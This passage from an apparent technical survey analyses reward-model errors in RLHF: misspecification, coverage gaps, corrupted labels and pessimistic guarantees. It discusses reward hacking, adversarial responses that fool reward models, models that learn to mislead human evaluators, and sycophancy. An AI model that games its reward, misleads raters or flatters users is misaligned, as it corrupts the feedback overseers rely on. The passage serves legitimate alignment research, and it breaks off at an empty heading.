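| Linear | 6.17 | 3 pages | 1.5 | 0 pages |
| Quadratic | 0 | 1 page | 0 | 1 page |
| Bounded, continuous | Undetermined | About 1 page | 0 | 1 page |

Overrating a three-page answer is therefore misspecification for the linear class and estimation error for the quadratic class. For the bounded class, r_fit, the best reward given unlimited data, has no single value at three pages, so more data would not determine the answer's reward.

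The last two columns show what changes if raters also score longer answers. The line's error at three pages falls from 6.17 to 1.5, so 4.67 of the original error came from scoring only shorter answers and 1.5 from using a straight line. The new line, 1.5 − x, is highest for an empty answer, whose true reward is 0, so the loss is 1 instead of 4. The quadratic class can recover the true reward either way, but it needs about 770 times fewer scores for the same precision at three pages when they are spread over the whole range.

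After about 720 scores for short answers, the estimated curvature is typically two standard errors from zero, which is evidence against a straight line. But these scores can't show that the quadratic holds for longer answers. If the true reward followed 2x − x² up to one page and stayed at 1 from there on, the quadratic would fit every score equally well, and its interval at three pages would shrink around −3 even though the true reward there was 1.

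### Ambiguity that comparisons cannot remove

The third developer's problem is called partial identifiability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines a reward as partially identifiable if a different reward would produce exactly the same human feedback. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study learners that infer rewards from behavior, and they analyze this ambiguity separately from errors in the assumed model of behavior. The distinction is useful here too, because a wider model class can fix the first developer's misspecification without resolving the third developer's ambiguity.

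Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when raters compare everything. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this under the common assumption that people compare short clips of behavior by the total reward in each. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no preference between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy in a task that ends on success. For example, if the constant turns a one-point loss per step into a one-point gain, the best policy may change from finishing quickly to delaying success.

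For a chatbot, the corresponding ambiguity doesn't affect how the answers to a prompt rank. Sound judgments and the Bradley–Terry model would determine that ranking, given enough comparisons linking all the answers.

### What a network does where the data stop

A large neural network could represent any of the curves in the example, so by capacity alone it resembles the third developer's class. But training returns a single function, with a definite score for every response, rather than a set of possible rewards. Zhao argues more generally that deep learning should be studied by considering the function class together with its training dynamics and the solution they select.

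Pretraining is part of that selection. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

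Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words. Ordinary preference data presumably contain few one-word answers, so the comparisons left the scores for these words largely undetermined, and pretraining shaped them instead.

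Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on varying amounts of data. Training on about 100,000 comparisons reduced the difference between models, but it remained in some models after 630,000. More of the same data can therefore change how a network extrapolates, but neither side of the dispute can assume this without testing it. A difference between two models doesn't show whether either is wrong, or which one.

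Bukharin and colleagues looked for clear mistakes by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. They targeted three leading reward models, of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and found responses that just repeated the prompt, had gibberish in the middle or lacked punctuation. In samples of about 50 per model, human judges agreed that the response was worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Most of these attacks didn't work on the other reward models, as one would expect if each network extrapolated differently beyond the preference data.

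They then tested the fix on reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one, and retrained from scratch. After two rounds of this, the same search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

This is good evidence that a small number of well-chosen comparisons can remove such errors, but weaker evidence about distant errors in general, because the search finds responses on which two reward models disagree and will miss any that both overrate. Bukharin and colleagues also did not test whether more comparisons of the original kind would have worked as well.

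In tasks with many steps, the correct score can also change with the policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies models that score partial solutions by how well the rest is likely to go, which depends on the policy that completes them. It therefore separates the reward model's error for the policy that generated its training data from the error caused by switching to a different policy. Even with the policy held fixed, its reward model overestimated more on unfamiliar problems. More samples from the original policy could reduce that overestimation, but they would not remove the error caused by switching policies.

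### Do uncertainty estimates widen far from the data?

If a reward model's uncertainty grew reliably with its error, developers could guard against distant mistakes without classifying them. Most methods measure something narrower. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a bound of the form

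|r* − proxy| ≤ b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) + constant.

Here e is the output of the network's last hidden layer for a response, M summarizes those outputs over the training data, and b sets the confidence level. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network. The square root is large for responses unlike the training data, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues use it as their uncertainty estimate. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response.

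However, the constant is only an upper limit on the remaining error, which can vary widely. In the example, the line converges to a reward that is 0.08 too low at half a page and 6.17 too high at three pages, so a single constant covering both would have to be at least 6.17. Without the constant, the rest of the bound shrinks like 1/√n. In experiments with a known gold reward, the square-root term tracked the gap between proxy and gold, so the approximation can work when the network's features are good enough.

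*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly makes the needed assumption that the size of the misspecification is bounded by a function of uncertainty, which it measures by disagreement among models and among annotators. This assumption is the point in dispute. At three pages, lines fitted to separate samples of 10,000 scores would nearly all agree to within a few tenths, but all would be about 6 too high. The raters' scores would be no more scattered there than elsewhere.

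Calibration on held-out data doesn't ensure that uncertainty estimates are reliable far from the preference data either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals until they contain, say, 90% of the scores in a calibration set. This coverage guarantee extends to new responses if they are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. For the line in the example, a simple version would give intervals of about ±1.65, which would contain 90% of scores for answers of up to a page and practically none at three pages. Pan, Yang and colleagues let the width vary between responses, which may help, but they warn that a severe shift during policy optimization could make the intervals unreliable. Their reported tests use existing datasets rather than responses from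 a policy being optimized.

*RewardUQ* (2026), the broadest comparison of these methods, has the same limitation. It tested two kinds of ensemble, a dropout method and a Bayesian linear layer, and none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more. Larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more overconfident. The confidence bounds were well calibrated on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, but the study deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the bounds hold for the responses that optimization finds.

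Bukharin and colleagues provide some evidence on that by training two reward models on the same gold labels with different random seeds. The models' disagreement had a correlation with the gold reward of only −0.05 on ordinary responses but −0.70 on adversarial ones, where high disagreement was therefore a sign of low quality. But the search for adversarial responses had selected them for disagreement, and a policy optimized in the usual way may drift toward different responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) includes a corresponding condition in its theory. Its limits on the harm from a search that adapts to earlier scores hold only if the assumed error bounds still apply to each new response, given the search's full history up to that point.

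A developer can also measure distance directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward were outliers in the reward model's internal representation, compared with responses from the reference policy. The pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets, and penalizing the distance reduced the exploitation. In the example, three pages is 8.7 standard deviations from the average scored answer, however many scores there are. A penalty on that distance wouldn't shrink as data accumulated, so it could restrain even the first developer. But unfamiliar answers can be good, and a developer can't tell those from the bad ones by distance alone.

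### If raters were asked

Collecting comparisons in the missing region helps only if people can judge the outputs there. They had little trouble with gibberish and repeated prompts, but optimization can also produce errors that are hard to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after RLHF on question answering and programming, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, sometimes with complete confidence. Training on comparisons of those answers would bring the proxy closer to the raters' judgments but leave it wrong about the true reward, because label bias would replace missing coverage as the source of error.

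Expert raters may not be enough to correct these errors. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, experts disagreed most about responses involving suicide and self-harm. Ratings of how well a response kept appropriate boundaries had an intraclass correlation of 0.087, so less than 9% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between responses. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over about 42 such experts would have a reliability of 0.8. But if the experts disagree because they hold different professional standards, that average would precisely measure a standard that perhaps none of them holds.

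*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's ratings of identical content spanned the whole scale, and suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine text, which would leave little to measure. It is unknown whether this is also true of bizarre text.

### A rule for classifying distant errors

To classify an error, first fix the model class, the training procedure and the way of collecting comparisons. Then ask what is the least change that would remove it:

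- **More comparisons of the same kind:** it is estimation error.
- **Comparisons of responses like the one misjudged:** it is a coverage gap. It survives unlimited data from the old process, so it isn't estimation error as defined here, but new data can still fix it.
- **A different model class, even with those comparisons:** it is approximation error that no choice of responses will cure.
- **Better judgments of those responses:** it is label bias.

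One error can have several parts: the line's error at three pages is mostly a coverage gap, and the rest is approximation error.

Estimation error is hard to distinguish from a coverage gap when responses are rare rather than absent. A language model usually gives every response some probability, so unlimited sampling would eventually include all of them. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response once in a billion samples. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses and would include 0.0002 of that kind on average. Seeing 100 of them would take about 50 billion comparisons. Unlimited data would remove the resulting error, so it is estimation error, as in the four-response example where maximum likelihood fails. But for any dataset a developer could afford, it behaves like a coverage gap, and the remedy is to choose different responses to compare.

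The rule is also hard to apply to a network without retraining it, because nobody can yet predict how additional ordinary comparisons will change the network's scores elsewhere. The rule's answer also holds only for the responses examined. When the experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* added comparisons aimed at one policy's exploits, the next policy mostly used different exploits, and each of these would need to be classified too.

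## What pessimistic guarantees are worth when the reward class or the labels are wrong

The standard guarantee for pessimism assumes that the model class contains the true reward and that raters' choices follow it. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly when people compare a language model's answers. When one fails, most of the proof still holds for whatever reward the fit converges to, so a pessimistic policy does well by that reward. How well it does by the true reward depends on how much the two rewards differ and on which responses they differ.

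### An identity for biased labels

Suppose for now that the model class can represent r_label, the reward implied by the raters' choices, and write b = r_label − r* for the label bias. The regret of a learned policy is the average true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy. Substituting r* = r_label − b gives

true regret = regret measured by r_label
+ average of b under the learned policy
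− average of b under the comparison policy.

In the three-response example, the best policy always gives A, the short correct answer, but the pessimistic developer chose B, the padded one. B scores 0.3 higher than A under r_label, so the regret measured by r_label is −0.3. The bias is 0.7 for B and 0 for A. The true regret is therefore −0.3 + 0.7 − 0 = 0.4, as before.

Pessimism bounds only the first term. The standard guarantee, with r_label in place of r*, limits that term to twice the penalty on the comparison policy, and this penalty shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons. More comparisons affect the other two terms only by changing which policy the developer ends up with.

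A bias that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally cancels out. Bias does harm when it overrates the learned policy's answers or underrates the comparison policy's answers. Caution about high scores does not protect against underrating. If raters score the best answer 0.5 too low, b is −0.5 for that answer and the last term adds 0.5 to the regret.

With limited data, pessimism can even make a bias matter more. If raters instead overrate B by only 0.3, its label-implied reward is 0.9, below A's 1.0, and plain maximization would usually pick A. But if raters have compared A with the standard answer about 500 times and B about 12,000 times, the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.02, and subtracting two of them typically leaves A at 0.80 and B at 0.86. The pessimistic developer picks B and loses 0.4, of which 0.1 is regret measured by the label-implied rewards and 0.3 is bias. More comparisons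 of A would correct this mistake.

### Coverage of the learned policy

To limit the bias term, a developer needs some information about the learned policy, such as its coverage coefficient. The earlier bound on a fixed proxy's average error also applies to b, so under the learned policy b averages at most √(the learned policy's coverage coefficient × mean square of b). The standard guarantee requires coverage of the comparison policy only, which is enough for estimation error but not for responses that raters consistently overrate.

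Pessimism does discourage policies with a high coefficient, but this protection wears off. Suppose the penalty on a policy is √(coefficient/n), and a developer has to choose between two policies:

- The first gives only a good tenth of the reference policy's responses, with a reward of 0.8 by either standard. Its coefficient is 10.
- The second gives only a different 1% of responses. Raters' choices imply a reward of 1.0 for these, but the true reward is 0.5. Its coefficient is 100.

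With 1,000 comparisons the lower bounds are 0.70 and 0.68, so the developer chooses the first policy. With 10,000 they are 0.77 and 0.90, and the developer loses 0.3 by choosing the second. The choice changes at about 1,170 comparisons. Below that number, the penalty for scarce data also happens to protect the developer from the bias.

A chi-squared penalty, which is in effect a penalty on the coefficient, can prevent the switch if it doesn't fade with n. To see what this achieves, let the developer maximize average proxy reward minus β times the coefficient. Write K for the learned policy's coefficient, K† for the comparison policy's, and e for the root-mean-square error of the proxy over the reference policy's responses. Then:

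1. The learned policy is the maximizer, so its shortfall in proxy reward is at most β(K† − K).
2. Errors in the proxy add at most e√K + e√K†.
3. For any β, e√K is at most βK + e²/(4β).

When we add these up, K cancels:

true regret ≤ e√K† + βK† + e²/(4β).

With β = e/(2√K†), the right-hand side is 2e√K†. This bound depends only on the comparison policy's coverage, even though the learned policy's bias is now controlled too. But e includes label bias as well as estimation error, so as the amount of data grows, the bound approaches 2√K† times the root-mean-square bias.

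In the two-policy example, the root-mean-square bias is 0.05 and this choice of β is 0.0079. The penalty is then 0.08 for the first policy and 0.79 for the second, so the developer keeps the first no matter how much data arrives. If the second policy's responses really had been worth 1.0, the developer would have given up 0.2 by being cautious.

The developer also has to know roughly how large the bias is. A developer who trusted the labels would follow the theory for unbiased labels and shrink β like 1/√n. In the example, this developer would switch to the overrated responses once β fell below 0.0022. In the general bound, the term e²/(4β) would eventually grow like √n and exceed the whole range of rewards, making the bound vacuous.

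### Why bad labels leave a floor

The identity takes the bias as given. Other researchers assume only that some fraction of the labels may be bad, and study how much harm those labels could do. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Huber model from robust statistics, in which each label independently has probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution and otherwise follows the true reward.

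Suppose a fraction α = 10% of the labels are bad, and raters who judge by the true reward choose A over B 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. If the bad labels all favor B, the share of choices for A is 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%. As the data grows, the fitted gap converges to −0.02, which has the wrong sign, and the confidence interval shrinks around that value. In general, bad labels can reverse any gap smaller than log(1/(1 − 2α)). This threshold is 0.11 for α = 5%, 0.22 for 10% and 0.69 for 25%.

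A better method can't recover the truth from the same labels. Suppose sound raters choose A 55% of the time in one world and 45% in another. With α = 10%, the bad labels can bring both shares to exactly 50%, so the two worlds produce identical data. A policy then loses at least 0.10 on average in at least one of the two worlds, whatever probability it gives to A.

Biased raters fit this model because it doesn't limit how the bad labels err. But a bias that looks mild can correspond to a large α. In the three-response example, raters chose B over A 57% of the time instead of 40%. That shift would require 29% of the labels on this pair to be bad, all of them favoring B.

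Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, allow for worse corruption, in which an adversary inspects the dataset and then sets up to αn labels at will. The adversary can concentrate these changes where they do the most damage. If only 2% of the comparisons are between A and B, changing 1% of all labels is enough to alter half of them and turn an 88% preference for A into 38%. Human raters' biases can be just as concentrated, even without such planning. Raters who share users' false beliefs may mislabel very few comparisons overall but a large share of those that involve such beliefs.

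### The bounds for corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona's proof shows where the floor comes from. They assume a reward that is linear in d known features and fit it by maximum likelihood. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is an average of one error term per comparison. Uncorrupted labels contribute random errors that mostly cancel, leaving a gradient of size about √(d/n), measured relative to the spread of the data. But the errors from corrupted labels can all point in the same direction. There are at most αn of them, each of bounded size, so together they can add about √α to the gradient, however large n is.

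To turn a gradient into an error in the weights, they divide by the smallest possible curvature of the loss,

γ = 1/(2 + exp(W) + exp(−W)),

where W bounds the length of the weight vector. The pessimistic policy's regret against any comparison policy is then at most a constant times

√(dκ) × [√α + √((d + log(1/δ))/n)]/γ,

plus a regularization term that also shrinks with n. Here κ, the relative condition number, measures how much the comparison policy's responses vary in directions that the dataset hardly tested.

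If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space (uniform coverage), the lasting term becomes α/(γξ), where ξ measures how well they cover the direction they cover least. The guarantee then holds without pessimism, for the policy that maximizes the estimated reward.

| Source | What may be wrong | Coverage needed | Data | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Labels reversed at random, at a known rate | Every policy in the class | Regret falls like n^(−1/4), improved to n^(−1/2) by Zhou, Wu and Orabona | Nothing, for linear features |
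| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | Up to αn labels, set by an adversary | Comparison policy | Regret falls like n^(−1/2) | Order √α |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | The same | Uniform | Regret falls like n^(−1/2) | Order α/ξ |
| *Square χPO* | Each label with probability α | Comparison policy | Regret falls like n^(−1/2) | Order √α |

Chowdhury and colleagues gave a rate of 1/√n for labels reversed at random, but Zhou, Wu and Orabona say that this result amounts to only n^(−1/4) in the general case. They prove the 1/√n rate for the same algorithm, a corrected form of DPO. They also show that if an adversary sets some of the labels, the algorithm's bound keeps a √α term like the pessimistic method's. The algorithm still needs data that cover every policy in the class, because DPO has no measure of uncertainty that would let it avoid poorly covered policies.

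The lasting terms are large for realistic numbers of features. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d, α/ξ is at least dα. With 4,000 features, dα is below 1 only if fewer than one label in 4,000 is corrupted, or 25 in a dataset of 100,000. The first bound has the same threshold when κ = 1. The factor 1/γ, which reaches 22 for W = 3, makes the terms larger still. These are worst cases, and a real dataset with far more bad labels may do little harm. But better analysis can't shrink the terms much under uniform coverage, because Zhou, Wu and Orabona point to a known lower bound of order dα for learning from numerical rewards. If d directions are tested equally and an adversary corrupts labels for only one of them, the corrupted share of that direction's labels is d times the overall share. Without uniform coverage, the known lower bound is of order α and their upper bound is of order √α, and nobody has closed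 the gap.

### Corrupted responses as well as labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gives the earliest of these results for adversarial corruption. It covers tasks with many steps, and its adversary may alter both the recorded behavior and the labels in a fraction α of the comparisons. The method first fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the weights that best explain some subset containing a fraction 1 − α of the comparisons, alternating between choosing the subset and refitting the weights. When the data lack uniform coverage, it then builds a confidence set and looks for a pessimistic policy.

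What remains depends on coverage:

- With uniform coverage, the regret is nearly proportional to α, once n is at least of order 1/α².
- If the data cover only the policy the method has to match, the regret is of order α^(1/4), and n must be of order 1/α³.
- Under an additional coverage condition, the regret is of order √α, again with n of order 1/α².

For α = 1%, the three powers are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.10. The "nearly proportional" bound also includes a factor of about exp(√log(1/(2δα))), which is 14 at 95% confidence. The required sample sizes grow quickly with the number of features. In the second case n is of order d⁵/α³, so ten features and 10% corruption require roughly 100 million comparisons in a one-step task, ignoring constants. Data beyond these amounts would not lower the bounds, because corruption already accounts for most of the remaining error.

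Zhou, Wu and Orabona found an error in the proof for uniform coverage, which used 1/4 as the smallest slope of the logistic curve when it is the largest. The slope is 1/4 when two responses are evenly matched, which is also when a rater's choice is most informative about small differences in reward. When the rewards differ by 6, the slope is about a hundred times smaller. A correct bound therefore needs the factor 1/γ, which the original lacked. A revised proof by Mandal and colleagues includes an exponential factor, exp(2L), where L bounds the size of the features. The correction makes the constant larger but does not change the dependence on α.

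Zhou, Wu and Orabona's √α bound improves on α^(1/4) under comparable coverage, but they acknowledge that their problem is easier because their adversary can change only labels.

### Flexible reward models and a bounded loss

*Square χPO* drops the assumption of a linear reward. It replaces the logarithmic loss in the chi-squared method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues with the squared difference between the label and the predicted choice probability. If a model gives a choice a probability of one in a million and a corrupted label records that choice, the logarithmic loss for that comparison is 13.8. The squared loss never exceeds 1, so a few bad labels can't dominate the fit.

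For a finite policy class that contains the ideal penalized policy, and a suitable penalty strength, the regret against a comparison policy is of order

exp(2R) × √K† × [√(log(number of policies/δ)/n) + √α],

times a ratio of reward ranges, where R is the largest possible reward. Only the comparison policy needs coverage. But with 1% corruption and a comparison policy that gives only the best 1% of responses, √K† × √α is already 1, the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

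The paper suggests that the dependence on the corruption rate α can be improved from √α to α, and a short argument supports this for unlimited data. Under the Huber model, bad labels move each choice probability by at most α. The true probabilities are in the model class by assumption, so the best fit is at least as close to the corrupted probabilities as the true ones are. Its root-mean-square distance from the true probabilities is therefore at most 2α. For 1% corruption, 2α is 0.02, whereas √α is 0.10.

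Both papers by Zhou and coauthors also find that corruption does more damage when it comes after random noise. Suppose sound raters are evenly split between A and B, 10% of labels are corrupted and all favor A, and a developer corrects for a known 25% rate of random reversals. If the corruption comes first, as when biased raters also click carelessly, it raises the share for A to 55%, the reversals reduce it to 52.5%, and the correction restores 55%. If the reversals come first, as when someone tampers with a finished dataset, they leave the share at 50%, the corruption raises it to 55%, and the correction raises it to 60%, so the error is 10 percentage points instead of 5.

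Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested this with GPT-2 Large and 1,697 synthetic comparisons about personal finance. They deliberately reversed 10% of the labels, either before or after a step that reversed labels at random. With a random reversal rate of 27%, the trained model beat its starting point in 69.6% of comparisons when the deliberate reversals came first and 65.4% when they came second. At a rate of 38%, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%. The difference at 27% is within the variation between runs, and the difference at 38% is clearer.

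### When no reward in the class is right

All the bounds so far assume that the model class contains the true reward, so any error comes from the labels alone. If the class is too narrow, the fit converges to r_fit instead. The regret identity still holds with b = r_fit − r*, which now includes approximation error.

A developer fitted a straight line to scores for answers of up to one page, when the true reward for an answer of x pages was 2x − x². The line converged to x + 1/6, and pessimism chose three pages. The best length was one page, but according to the line, the regret from choosing three pages instead is −2. The line overrates three pages by 6.17 and one page by 0.17, so the true regret is −2 + 6.17 − 0.17 = 4.

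*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures misspecification by ζ, the largest error that the best reward in the class makes on any prompt and response. For straight lines on answers of up to three pages, ζ is 1.125, and the best line is 1.125 − x. The developer's line is off by more than five times ζ at three pages, because fitting a line to scores for short answers doesn't minimize the largest error across all lengths.

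For linear rewards, there is a limit on how much a dataset can magnify ζ. With unlimited data, the fitted reward of a response with features φ is off by at most

ζ × (1 + √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)),

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the scored responses. The square root is the same coverage term that a pessimistic penalty uses. At three pages it is 8.7, which is why the standard error there was 8.7/√n. Poor coverage therefore magnifies estimation error and misspecification alike, but only the estimation error is then divided by √n.

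A developer who knew ζ could subtract this limit as well. With ζ = 1.125 and unlimited scores, the pessimistic choice is then about 0.58 pages, and the loss is 0.18 instead of 4. But the developer can't learn ζ from the short answers. Among answers of up to a page, the best line is off by at most 0.125, and a developer who subtracted 0.125 would still choose three pages.

Hong and colleagues also need to know ζ for their main guarantees, but they use it to make their learner optimistic. The learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward, tries the response and observes a noisy numerical reward. An optimistic learner that wrongly favored three-page answers would soon receive scores near −3 for them, whereas a pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset receives no such correction. Hong and colleagues' regret bounds include explicit misspecification terms and reduce to known results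 when the reward class contains the true reward.

Comparing the learner with the best policy under a KL penalty reduces the loss caused by small reward errors. If a reward is within ζ of the truth everywhere, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective under that reward falls short of the best policy by at most ζ²/(2τ) on the true penalized objective, where τ is the penalty strength. Without a penalty, the shortfall in reward can be as large as 2ζ. For ζ = 0.1 and τ = 1, these bounds are 0.005 and 0.2. The improvement comes partly from a less demanding standard, since the comparison policy is also penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

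### A small error that hides the best response

Even when some reward in the class is nearly right everywhere, a learner may be unable to find it. The standard demonstration comes from linear bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option whose reward is assumed to be linear in its features. In 4,000 dimensions, a million vectors of length 1 can all be nearly perpendicular, with pairwise inner products between −0.12 and 0.12. Suppose these are the features of a million responses, one of which has a true reward of 0.85 while the rest have 0.

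A linear reward whose weights are 0.85 times the good response's features gets that response exactly right and is off by at most 0.1 on the others, so ζ is at most 0.1. But raters comparing any two of the other responses are equally likely to choose either, so their choice doesn't help identify the good one. A learner has to try about half a million responses on average to find it. If rewards were exactly linear, the number of comparisons needed would depend on the 4,000 features and not on the million responses. With N responses and d features, the same construction gives a loss of about ζ√d/(2√log N).

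Now suppose a dataset contains unlimited comparisons among the 999,999 worthless responses. These comparisons cover every direction in feature space, so the standard guarantee would bound regret near zero even against the good response, which no rater has seen. But the fitted reward is zero for every response, so the developer has no reason to choose the good one. The last term of the identity accounts for the whole loss of 0.85, because the fit underrates the best response.

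Developers can avoid one source of approximation error by fitting a general preference model instead of a reward function. An iterative version of *Square χPO* does this, then searches for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. The guarantee still assumes that the class of preference models contains the true probabilities. It also requires more coverage, since Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that covering a single good policy isn't enough in this setting. Corruption still adds an error term of order √α, up to a logarithmic factor, that more data doesn't remove. The bound multiplies this term by a limit on the chi-squared divergence, rather than by the square root of that limit. If raters consistently prefer padded answers, the policy with the highest win rate under their preferences will also give padded answers.

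## Whether length and sycophancy exploits fade as reward models and datasets grow

Two familiar exploits, padding an answer and agreeing with the user, offer a test of whether scarce data or biased labels cause reward errors. If reward models overrate long or agreeable answers because they learned from too few comparisons, the error should shrink as datasets and models grow. If raters themselves overrate such answers, the error should level off, or even grow as reward models learn the raters' preferences more accurately.

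In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace length bias and sycophancy to flaws in the preference data, and write that a larger dataset cannot fix these problems and may make them worse. That follows if the labels are the cause, but whether they are is disputed.

### How scarce data can favor long answers

Chance alone poorly explains a general preference for length. Suppose a reward model had to learn a single weight, the value of one extra unit of length. With 100,000 comparisons between equally good answers that differ by one unit, the standard error of that weight would be about 0.006.

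Scarce data can still produce a preference for length indirectly, if the reward model is bad at recognizing quality. Let quality and length both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and let raters care only about quality. If the reward model perceives quality with an error of variance v, its best estimate of quality gives length a weight of

0.3v/(0.91 + v).

A model with no information about quality gives length a weight of 0.3. The weight falls to 0.15 when v is 0.91 and to 0.03 when v is 0.1. Relying on length is sensible for predicting ordinary comparisons, but a policy can exploit it because padding adds length without adding quality.

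This kind of exploit always favors longer answers, and it fades as the reward model gets better at detecting quality. More data or a larger network may produce this improvement. If a network is too small to detect quality however much data it is trained on, its remaining reliance on length is approximation error.

If raters give length some weight, the reward model's weight on length converges to theirs. Some of that weight may be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes more useful. If raters value a unit of length at 0.5 and it is really worth 0.3, the bias is 0.2. So a reward model whose preference for length levels off above zero doesn't prove that the labels are biased.

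### Early findings and finished models

Three studies made these exploits well known. Shapira and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022) among those who found that larger language models tend to be more sycophantic. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that reward models' preference for length strongly influenced RLHF results, often more than other features did. Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy found that preference models, like people, favored agreement and often scored it above a correct answer.

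Later studies of finished language models disagree about the effect of size. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score images and found a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. The p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of about six models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found the opposite on legal questions that cite false authorities. A model with 120 billion parameters scored 13.4% for robustness, while one with 8 billion scored 20.3%. But the two models came from different developers, so they differ in more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the trend depends on the setting and lists model family, preference data and evaluation design as possible confounds.

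A finished model's behavior also depends on its pretraining and on how hard its developers optimized it. Reward models offer a more direct test.

### Fifteen million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. The researchers paired answers to the same question from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down, and labeled the answer with more net votes as better. They trained preference models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters from a single family on about 15 million of these pairs, with the same learning rate and batch size. Each model saw each pair once.

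The effect of more data depended on what they tested:

- **Planted flaws.** These tests contain well-written answers that are off topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Losses fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- **Questions with checkable answers.** The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
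- **Matters of taste.** Wang, Lin and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. Losses soon stopped falling, and in some cases rose.

They conclude from the first result that too little training data may be why reward models overrate superficially good answers. The results on checkable questions fit the idea that recognizing quality takes both data and capacity.

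The flat results on matters of taste are harder to interpret. StackExchange voters and Chatbot Arena users are different people, so a model could learn the voters' preferences perfectly and still predict the users' choices badly. Part of the mismatch was style, because the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on both sets of human labels when Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. More training data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open.

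They also measured reliance on length by correlating the models' choices with which answer was longer, and this correlation tended to fall as data and model size grew. Early in training, a model chose the longer answer in 82% of the pairs where voters had preferred it, but also in 43% of the pairs where voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. We would expect this pattern if the model started with length as a stand-in for quality and gradually learned to recognize quality itself.

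Throughout, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did, which Wang, Lin and colleagues take as a sign of over-reliance. But a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences exactly can also show this gap, because it always chooses the answer with the higher reward, while the raters' choices are noisy. In the earlier best-of-100 example, where raters give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, the correlation is about 0.20 for individual labels and about 0.30 for such a model. The decline with scale is better evidence of over-reliance, since it shows that at least part of the reliance was removable.

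The decline also appeared under optimization. Wang, Lin and colleagues generated 256 answers to each prompt in a set and used the preference models to select the best. The selected answers got shorter on average as training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model selected shorter answers than the 7-billion one. Whether this counted as progress depended on the judge. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is instructed to value conciseness, the largest model's results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs, but on Alpaca Eval, whose AI judge tends to favor longer answers, they peaked at 0.6 million.

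Finally, they used the preference models as starting points for training on ordinary preference datasets. One test, OffsetBias, uses well-written but wrong answers. With a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, starting from the 7-billion-parameter preference model raised accuracy on this test from 78.9% to 86.6%. With another dataset of about 800,000, accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 85.7%. The extra votes helped more when ordinary comparisons were scarce, as expected under the data-shortage account.

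### The same comparisons, larger networks

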